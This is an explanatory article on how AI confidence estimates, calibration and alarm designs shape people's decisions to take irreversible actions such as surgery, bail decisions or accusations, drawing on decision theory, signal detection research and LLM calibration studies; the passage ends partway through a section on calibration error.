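# How AI Confidence Estimates Affect Human Willingness to Take Irreversible Action

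## Confidence, decision thresholds and actions that cannot be undone

Doctors, loan officers, judges, intelligence analysts and soldiers increasingly make decisions with advice from AI systems, and that advice often comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science study how these estimates change what people do. The question matters most for irreversible decisions, because a person who acts too soon on weak advice cannot correct the mistake.

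A surgeon might examine a scan of a lump in a patient's breast while software that has analyzed the same scan displays "malignant, 92%". The software is a *decision-support system*, which ranks, scores or recommends options while a human makes the formal decision. The 92% is a *confidence estimate*, which is any signal of how likely an AI output is to be right, whether a number, a phrase or a color. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of text-producing AI system behind chatbots, might instead write "this looks malignant, but I'm not sure". Doubt expressed in words is called *verbalized uncertainty*.

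*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. If the software gives a group of lumps a 92% chance of being malignant and about 92 of every 100 prove malignant, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated estimate can still rest on weak evidence in a particular case. Two patients may both get 92%, one from a sharp image of a common tumor and the other from a blurred image of a rare one. *Analytic confidence* is how sound the basis for a probability estimate is, and a percentage alone does not show it.

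The surgeon still has to turn the number into a decision. Suppose she operates only when she thinks cancer is at least 85% likely. That 85% is her *decision threshold*, the minimum probability of being right at which a person acts. The right threshold depends on how bad a needless operation is compared with a missed cancer. Removing the breast is an *irreversible action* because its main consequences cannot be undone without unacceptable harm, effort or expense. She could order a biopsy first, and the benefit of keeping the choice open until the result arrives is the *option value of waiting*. She could also decline to give a verdict because she does not know enough, which is *judgment suspension*. Following the software is *reliance*, or *overreliance* if the software is wrong.

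### Two routes to the same operation

Suppose that the surgeon had estimated from the scan a 70% chance of cancer, well below the 85% she requires to operate. The display can change her decision in two ways. She may treat the displayed 92% as evidence, raise her own estimate to 88% and operate. Or she may keep her 70% estimate but expect little blame for following the software's recommendation, so that 65% now seems enough. Both cases look the same in the hospital's records, which show that the software indicated cancer and the surgeon operated.

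The two cases need different remedies, however. If the display raised her belief, a more accurate figure would protect the patient, because seeing 75% might have left her below her original threshold of 85%. If the display lowered her threshold, a more accurate figure does little, because she is now willing to operate at 65%.

Studies that record only whether people agree with an AI cannot distinguish these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used more careful measures, 20 of them with novices. It points out that agreement alone does not show how the advice influenced a person, or whether the person could tell good advice from bad. The experiments therefore measure overreliance and also underreliance, which is the rejection of correct advice. But these measures still count choices, so a surgeon who follows a wrong recommendation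 is counted as overreliant whether the 92% persuaded her or only reassured her.

One solution is to ask for the probability and the decision separately. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to indicate on a slider how likely a disease was and to say whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. With both answers for each case, the researchers can estimate how heavily radiologists weigh a false alarm against a missed disease, which determines their decision threshold.

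Another solution is to hold the information constant and see whether behavior still changes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a theory of why it might. In the model, a recommendation acts as a default that people are reluctant to depart from. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk score, for example, or a doctor may fear the consequences of not following the recommended procedure. They respond too strongly to recommendations even if they read the evidence correctly, and the model implies that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by withholding its recommendation.

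Kentucky judges were already receiving an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest when, in June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so a judge who cared only about information had little reason to decide differently. Yet *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions in those cases rose by 50%. Part of that rise came from judges who had previously ignored the predictions and now had to consider them. After correcting for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise to the recommendation alone among marginal cases, those near the line between moderate and high risk.

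Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with its designers if the defendant reoffends. The data don't directly measure what judges believed or feared, and some may simply have deferred to the policy. Either way, new information about the defendants is a poor explanation. The recommendation also pushed judges toward the milder choice, so facing less blame for a mistake need not make people harsher. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed, but a publicly visible mistake was more damaging to a judge near the election.

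Psychologists already describe much of this with signal detection theory, which treats a decision as an attempt to detect a signal in noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the theory to people who work with automated aids. Sensitivity is the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before a person responds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

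The criterion is similar to the decision threshold, but it depends on how common signals are as well as on how bad each kind of error is. A signal is more probable after an alarm, so a sensible operator needs less visual evidence before she acts. Her criterion falls, but the overall probability at which she acts may stay the same. A researcher who sees only the lower criterion could mistake a change in her belief for a change in her threshold.

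Experiments in this tradition have also found that people adjust their criterion too little when probabilities or payoffs change. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews the evidence for this "sluggish beta" (beta is the symbol for the criterion) and reports it in people both with and without automated aids. If the same is true of grave decisions, people will not raise their standards enough when an error becomes permanent. That is a large extrapolation from the aided experiments, in which people listened for sounds or decided whether to run a simulated production process.

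### Degrees of irreversibility

Most actions are only partly reversible. They differ in how much of the damage people can repair, how quickly they can do it, and how much money and effort that takes. A surgeon can reconstruct a breast but cannot restore the original. A lender may recover part of a bad loan from collateral or through the courts. An intelligence agency that wrongly names someone as a spy can withdraw the accusation, but by then the person may have lost their career and the agency may have exposed its source.

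Targeting is the extreme case of an action that cannot be undone. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification functions contributed to both accidents. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and was made easier by an organizational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

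A high threshold for action does not guarantee against permanent harm, because the consequences of waiting can also be irreversible. A tumor may spread while the surgeon waits for the biopsy, and an air-defense crew that hesitates over a real missile may be killed by it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Concern that people accept a machine's output too readily goes back to aviation research of the 1990s. Airline computers had begun to monitor engines, plan fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults, and psychologists suspected that these aids created new errors while preventing many others. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, examines this tendency in pilots of highly computerized cockpits. It distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no prompt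 comes, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a false prompt without checking it or despite other evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, measured how often people overlook events that an automated aid misses and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, and half of them had an automated monitoring aid. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. The aid missed six events, and students who had it overlooked an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the rest.

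Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more commission errors. This fits the idea that automation can lower people's threshold for acting by making errors feel less like their own, but the evidence is a correlation among 39 people.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of fire. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka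 found that one kind of training helped somewhat. Students who learned about the two errors beforehand made on average 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, or reminding them on screen to do so made no detectable difference.

People may follow false prompts because they discount the contrary evidence or because they never look at it. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written emergency in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The students were told how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable one and showed no preference for the computer. This suggests the students in the simulator mostly had not looked at the contrary evidence.

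In one further scenario, 69 students imagined a car in which either the computer or the gauges indicated engine trouble while the other showed nothing wrong. They were more willing to stop in a safe neighborhood than in a dangerous one. In another, 61 students imagined a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. They leaned toward shutting it down, even if the less reliable source recommended it, and more strongly when failing to act could release radioactivity. The students could see how reliable each source was, so they were responding to the consequences of an error. Skitka treats this as a bias toward action, but a sensible person might do the same, since a modest chance of a radiation leak can justify some hours without electricity.

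The definition has since spread well beyond aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies it to overreliance on AI systems in general and attributes harms to this overreliance, ranging from false legal accusations to death.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency: people discard an algorithm's advice in favor of their own judgment despite evidence that they should rely on it. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an influential 2015 paper found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) later pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found that the average aversion to AI was small (a standardized difference of −0.21) and depended heavily on the setting.

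Algorithm aversion and automation bias can appear in the same field, even among people doing the same job. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues varied, but on average they showed "automation neglect", giving the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. If that holds for irreversible acts, experiments with trivial stakes will overstate how readily people follow an AI. People may be more wary because they believe the advice less or because they set a higher threshold for acting on it, and counting rejections cannot distinguish between the two.

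### Stand-ins for irreversible acts

No ethics board would let researchers remove healthy organs or fire missiles to test a display. Experts are also expensive. Agarwal and colleagues could not afford a separate group of radiologists for each version of their experiment, so each radiologist worked under every version in turn. The radiologists knew that the cases came from old patient records, and no patient would receive the treatment or follow-up they recommended.

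Other researchers have used tasks further removed from real irreversible actions. Skitka used simulators and imagined emergencies. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied confidence scores with 184 people who solved logic puzzles, where misplaced reliance results in a wrong answer. Such tasks are useful because the researcher knows the correct solution and can vary the confidence score at will.

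Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with the help of an AI or a human adviser. They defend using the public on the grounds that relatively junior personnel do this work and that there is no reason to expect ordinary adults to judge differently. This defense is stronger for how people form beliefs than for the threshold at which they act. A civilian may weigh the adviser's reliability much as a junior operator does, but a civilian's wrong answer kills nobody and leads to no inquiry. Any experiment without real consequences has the same limitation, because participants can interpret a percentage much as they would at work but largely lack the fear, blame and regret that help set a threshold.

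Records of real decisions, like those of the Kentucky judges, capture choices that had real consequences, but researchers have to infer what the judges believed from what they did. The records also lack the outcomes that only the other choice would have revealed. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have fled, and a hospital may never learn whether a patient it sent home had the disease. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having five chest specialists assess every case and treating their average judgment as the correct answer. This method covers every patient, but its standard is only as good as the specialists' judgment.

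## When a confidence estimate justifies acting, in theory

A security agency suspects an employee of spying and must decide whether to accuse her. If she is a spy, the accusation is worth B more than doing nothing. If she is innocent, it costs C, because it ruins her career and frightens her colleagues. When the probability of her guilt is p, accusing her is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)C

and doing nothing is worth zero. The agency should therefore accuse her only when

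p > C / (B + C).

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. Suppose B is 1 and C is 4, so a false accusation does four times as much harm as a true one does good. The threshold is then 4/5, or 80%. At a 90% probability of guilt, an accusation is worth 0.5 on average, and at 70% it is worth −0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. The surgeon who operates at 85% acts as if a needless operation were between five and six times as bad as a correct one is good.

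Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, identify a forerunner of this arithmetic in Charles Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from forecasting tornadoes. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that their version assumes the doctor has no further tests to order.

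B is the difference between acting and doing nothing, so when inaction is dangerous, B grows and the threshold falls. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is fairly improbable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Thresholds can also vary widely for the same disease. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) describe a study in which clinicians in South Africa made choices about imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied a threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient and about 3% for an unstable one.

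Doctors do not necessarily use the threshold that the formula gives. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most physicians say they would not treat tuberculosis at a probability below 20–50%, while the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs is 2–3%. One possible reason is that clinicians count a death they cause as worse than a death they allow. The evidence for this is mixed. When researchers added cost and regret to the calculation for 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, but a similar step for 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh left it almost unchanged. The physicians were more reluctant to treat than the formula justifies, so if an AI's confidence led them to treat at lower probabilities, some of their patients would benefit.

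### The option to wait

The agency seldom has to decide today. Suppose that another month of surveillance would settle the question for certain and would cost d, which covers the staff's time and the secrets that a real spy could pass on in the meantime. If the agency waits, it will accuse her only if she is guilty, so waiting is worth pB − d. Accusing her now is worth pB − (1 − p)C. The gain from a correct accusation is the same either way and cancels out. Accusing her now is better only if the expected harm of a mistake, (1 − p)C, is smaller than the cost of waiting, which means that

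p > 1 − d/C.

With C at 4 and d at 0.1, the agency should accuse her at once only if p is above 97.5%. Waiting is better than dropping the case whenever pB is greater than d, which here means p above 10%. The agency should therefore keep watching when p is between 10% and 97.5%, a range that replaces the old threshold of 80%.

| Probability of guilt | Average value of accusing now | Average value of waiting |
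|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 97.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived this pair of thresholds for medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test in between. Their method also covers tests that make mistakes. If the surveillance exposes a share Se of spies and clears a share Sp of innocent employees, Böttcher and Felder's version of the formulas becomes

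lower threshold = [(1 − Sp)C + d] / [(1 − Sp)C + Se·B]

upper threshold = [Sp·C − d] / [Sp·C + (1 − Se)B].

If both shares are 90%, the agency should wait when the confidence estimate is between about 38% and 95%. This range is narrower than before because the surveillance may give a wrong result. Higher surveillance costs also narrow the range. Even perfect surveillance stops being worthwhile once it costs 0.8, when the two thresholds meet at 80% and the agency again chooses only between accusing and doing nothing.

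Irreversibility raises C. Suppose the truth will come out in a month whatever the agency does, and that the agency could then fully repair a false accusation at a loss of 0.2. C falls from 4 to 0.2, and the agency should accuse her at once if the probability is above 50%. If the loss from repair were smaller than the loss from waiting, there would be no reason to wait. An act that is harder to undo therefore needs a higher probability to justify it, even if nobody's beliefs about the facts have changed.

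Economists reached the same conclusion while studying land and roads. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop land whose future value in its natural state is unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this substitution.

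Fisher writes the option value of waiting as the difference between two quantities:

E[max(act, do not act)] − max(E[act], E[do not act]).

E stands for the average over everything that might be true. The first term is the value a person can expect if she learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the value she can expect if she chooses now. In the spying case, at 90%, learning first is worth 0.9 and choosing now is worth 0.5. The option value is therefore 0.4, and the agency should be willing to give up as much as that to wait. The option value can never be negative, because a person can always ignore information she gets before deciding.

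Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that is considering a factory does not know whether the price of its product will rise or fall. If it builds now, it cannot recover the money. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent, and that in both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD lists three conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information.

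The argument is strongest for all-or-nothing choices, such as an accusation, an amputation or a missile launch. For choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to cut down, economists have found exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognize, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

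Waiting can also eliminate the opportunity to act. If there is a 50% chance that a guilty employee will flee abroad during the month of surveillance, waiting halves the expected benefit of catching her, and the confidence needed to accuse her at once falls from 97.5% to about 87%.

### What an overstated percentage costs

Now suppose the agency uses software to analyze employees' access to secret files. The software displays a 98% probability that this employee is a spy, but only 90% of the people to whom it gives that figure are guilty. If the agency trusts the figure, accusing her immediately seems to be worth 0.90 and waiting 0.88, so it accuses her. At the true probability of 90%, accusing her immediately is worth 0.50 and waiting 0.80.

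Over 100 such cases, an agency that accuses at once catches 90 spies and ruins 10 innocent people. At 1 point gained per spy and 4 lost per innocent person, its total is 50. An agency that waits catches the same 90 spies and loses 10 points to surveillance, for a total of 80. An agency that believes the overstated figure therefore misses a good reason to wait.

The harm comes entirely from losing the option to learn more before acting. If the agency had no way to learn more, its threshold would be 80%, and it would be right to accuse at either 90% or 98%. The opposite error, of equal size, would do much less damage. If the software displayed 90% when the truth was 98%, the agency would wait and get 0.88 instead of 0.90. When waiting does little harm and the act is permanent, an overconfident system is therefore far more dangerous than an equally underconfident one.

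The danger grows with the stakes. If the loss from a mistake is 100 instead of 4, the agency should wait unless the probability is above 99.9%. Checking that a system is right 99.9% of the time when it displays that figure would take thousands of such cases with known outcomes, and few organizations make grave decisions that often.

This calculation assumes that people believe the AI's confidence estimate. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight on average. An official who similarly treated a 98% estimate as 95% would still wait. Better calibration would correct the mistake of an official who does believe the estimate, although some experiments suggest that calibrated scores alone may not be enough to improve people's decisions.

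### Alarms and the people who answer them

Most warning systems give no percentage. They sound an alarm or stay silent, and the operator has to decide how much that is worth. In signal detection theory, noise and signals form two overlapping bell curves on a scale of strength of evidence. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks, and the criterion, c, is the point on the scale above which she responds. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculate both from her hit rate H and her false-alarm rate F:

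d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose an inspector rejects 84% of faulty products and 16% of sound ones. Her d′ is about 2 and her c is 0. A month later she rejects 93% of faulty products and 31% of sound ones. Her d′ is still about 2, but her criterion, c, has dropped to −0.5. She catches more faults because she rejects more products of both kinds.

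With a decision threshold of 80% and equal numbers of signals and non-signals, a person should respond only if the evidence is at least four times as likely to appear when there is a signal as when there isn't. If only one case in ten is a signal, the evidence should be at least 36 times as likely.

Recent research applies the theory to AI advice by treating correct advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person with a negative criterion tends to accept whatever the AI recommends. This improves her results if the AI is more accurate than she is, and can hurt them if it is less accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example. Participants who saw only the AI's overall advice responded to it correctly in 61.8% of trials, meaning they followed it when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong. When they also had explanations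 and separate advice for each type of data, the figure was 66.9%. They accepted more advice, most of it correct, but were no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The richer display made no detectable difference to how often they overrode the AI when it was wrong, so it gave no added protection against a mistaken recommendation to take irreversible action.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes two habits, compliance (acting because an alarm sounds) and reliance (doing nothing because it is silent). This sense of "reliance" is much narrower than the usual one in AI research. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), explain that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. Designers usually set alarms to go off easily because they consider a miss worse than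 a false alarm. The resulting false alarms lead to the "cry-wolf" effect, in which operators respond slowly or stop responding. For irreversible actions, excessive compliance is the more worrying habit.

Wiczorek and Meyer measure compliance as the drop in a person's criterion after a red light, and reliance as the rise after a green one. Some change is sensible, so a change alone does not show that a person has changed it too much. They had 80 students in Tel Aviv inspect products in a simulation, first alone and then with a warning system. Students made too little use of a system that was more accurate than they were, and followed a less accurate one that they would have done better to ignore. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the more accurate system but did not stop them from following the less accurate one. In Meyer's earlier experiment,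 *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students kept responding to warnings that carried no information, and found them particularly hard to ignore when they were part of the display being judged.

An alarm that only sounds or stays silent does not show an operator the probability she needs to compare with her threshold. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed alarms with several levels, each indicating how likely a real event is. They tested them on people who had to follow a moving target while monitoring a set of numbers. They concluded that these alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to their mental load.

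*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) shows how people use the levels. In this later experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could repair any container that the alarm system flagged. The researchers told them how often each type of alert was correct. All three alarm systems were equally sensitive and flagged 68 containers out of 100.

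| Alarm system | Alert | Share of alerts that were correct | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so the right threshold for repairing was a 50% chance of a fault. Students with the two-level alarm should therefore have repaired nothing, but they repaired more than half of the flagged containers. Students with four levels followed the formula almost exactly. Graded alarms reduced needless repairs and made no detectable difference to missed faults. If a needless repair had lost students four times as many points as a missed fault, only the red alerts on the graded systems would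 have justified a repair. If students could have checked a container first for a small points penalty, even an alert with an 88% chance of being correct would have been a reason to check.

Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the four-level result. The students may have merged the levels into two by treating yellow as green, in which case a simple alarm with a stricter setting might have worked equally well. Other findings are mixed. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) reports that people with graded alarms may respond less often overall but are more likely to respond to true alarms, especially when they are busy. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third level for student pilots watching for simulated collisions. The extra level sped up the pilots' responses when flying was easy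 but slowed them down when it was difficult.

### Three meanings of confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 90% leaves out information that a decision maker needs. Intelligence agencies often attach a level of confidence to a judgment as well as a probability. In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, points out that this could have meant that the claim was 90% likely to be true, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed. The paper divides analytic confidence into three parts.

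*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgment rests on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she is unlikely to have a rare disease because it is rare, or because many tests have found no sign of it. The probability may be the same, but the second judgment is more reliable.

*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far well-informed people could differ about the right probability. Climate scientists' detailed simulations leave little room for guesswork, but different models can still produce substantially different results.

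*Responsiveness to new information* is how much an estimate is likely to change with further study, given the time and money available. Estimates of the chance of a war between the United States and China by a certain date are highly speculative, and experts disagree widely. But another month of research would probably change few minds, so by this measure the estimates are firm.

Responsiveness determines the value of waiting, so the same probability can justify acting in one case and waiting in another. Consider again the employee with a 90% probability of guilt, where a false accusation is worth −4 and a month's delay subtracts 0.1. If the surveillance will reveal the truth, waiting is worth 0.8 and accusing her now is worth 0.5, so the agency should wait. If the surveillance will reveal nothing, the agency will face the same choice in a month and will have lost 0.1 to the delay. Waiting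 is then worth only 0.4, so the agency should accuse her now.

Most real investigations are somewhere in between. The US National Academies describe a patient with a 90% chance of heart disease, for whom an abnormal exercise test would raise the figure to 98% and a normal one would lower it to 76%. They explain that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. If the surveillance were as informative as that exercise test, a favorable report would lower the probability of guilt below 80%, so the agency would not accuse the employee. But the chance of such a report would be worth only about 0.07 to the agency, less than the 0.1 it would have to give up, so waiting would not be worthwhile even though the report could change its decision.

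Friedman and Zeckhauser use two American decisions to show how responsiveness matters in practice. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian site called al-Kibar was part of a weapons program, but they believed its reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and they had good opportunities to learn more. President Bush decided not to attack, and Israel destroyed the site later that year. In the fall of 2010 intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked for more information. By the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and he ordered a raid, although the head of the bin Laden team put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95% and the CIA's deputy director put it at 60%. The United States therefore attacked in the case where its analysts were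 less certain.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that changed between the fall and the spring. Waiting also became riskier, since the people in the compound might have noticed the surveillance or left. Both changes lower the threshold for acting immediately. The account relies partly on the memoirs of officials who took part. Bush also had a separate reason for restraint. According to Michael Hayden, then CIA director, the president said that his policy of preemptive attack required an imminent threat, which was hard to claim from a low-confidence estimate.

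A single percentage from an AI system does not show responsiveness, which is how much new evidence could change the estimate, and better calibration would not fix this. Even if the software has correctly estimated the probability of guilt from the files it was given, how far that probability could move by next month depends on whether the agency can tap a telephone, question a witness or spare staff for the case. A display could in principle list the missing evidence and how much each item might change the estimate. National security officials can apparently use such information, since they responded to all three parts of analytic confidence, including responsiveness, in Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey experiment.

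### Expected utility and the quality of evidence

It is harder to justify holding back because an estimate is unreliable. In classical decision theory, only the probability and the stakes matter. For example, one agency might know from long experience that 90% of employees with a certain pattern of behavior are spies, while a second has only vague evidence and thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 80% or 100%. If an accusation is worth 0 at 80% and 1 at 100%, the second agency can expect 0.5 on average, the same as the first. If neither can learn more, the second has no reason, on this theory, to be more cautious. Drawing on Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that many people would be more cautious anyway, but they add that most decision theorists regard this "ambiguity aversion" as a mistake.

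The objection is sound for a person whose own probability already accounts for the weakness of the evidence. An official who reads 98% on a screen may not have made that adjustment. If the software has seen few similar cases, she should move her estimate toward what she would have believed without the software, and only then apply the formula. Weak evidence is also often a sign that there is more to find out, which makes waiting more valuable even for someone with no special dislike of ambiguity.

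Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves reply on ethical grounds. Many people believe that a government should not harm someone without concrete justification, however likely it is that the person deserves it. American courts exclude hearsay and tell jurors not to convict on stereotypes, because a jury can become convinced of a defendant's guilt without reliable evidence of it. Similarly, even if a police force could show that its suspicions were statistically accurate, critics of racial profiling would object that it was burdening individuals without evidence about them personally.

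A decision theorist can accommodate part of this by making C larger when the evidence is weak. If C is 9 instead of 4 for accusing an innocent person on weak evidence, the threshold rises from 80% to 90%. The agency then can't set the threshold without knowing how good the evidence is, and a percentage alone will not show that. People who think no probability can justify punishment without evidence about the particular person would reject even this compromise and accept that some guilty people go free under their rule.

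## How accurate AI confidence estimates are

In the invented example, the agency's software displayed 98% for employees of whom only 90% were guilty. Real language models make errors of about the same size. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while only 79% of their answers were right. The size of the gap depends on the model, the difficulty of the question and how the system produces its estimate.

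### Four sources of confidence estimates

Software that reads scans is often a *classifier*, which sorts inputs into fixed categories. It calculates a raw score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a lump scores 3.4 for "malignant" and 1.0 for "benign", the usual formula gives

e^3.4 / (e^3.4 + e^1.0) ≈ 92%.

The formula doesn't guarantee that 92% of such lumps are malignant. It also gives a percentage for any image, even one unlike anything in the software's training data.

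A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, the probability is a less direct measure of confidence because it is the probability of one particular wording. If a true statement could be phrased in ten equally good ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. Companies often don't show token probabilities to their users.

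Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement was a useful warning. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, so at least five of the ten answers were the same wrong number.

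Finally, a user can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, usually after the answer. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, much as people round their own estimates. For *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the share was 61%.

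These methods can give different figures for the same answer because they measure different things: how likely the wording is, how stable the answer is, and what the model has learned to write when asked how sure it is. Written reasoning also affects token probabilities, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C becomes a very probable next token, however weak the reasoning was. In three models, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were often slightly less well calibrated.

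Inside a model, accuracy and stated confidence can be almost unrelated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in models' internal activity that tracked quite accurately whether an answer was right, and a separate pattern that governed stated confidence. The similarity between the two was below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A model may therefore contain better information about its own accuracy than it reports.

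### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 55 are right. Then

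ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125.

Because the ECE is an average, it can understate the danger for irreversible actions. An agency with a confidence threshold of 80% would act only on the answers marked 90%, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out.

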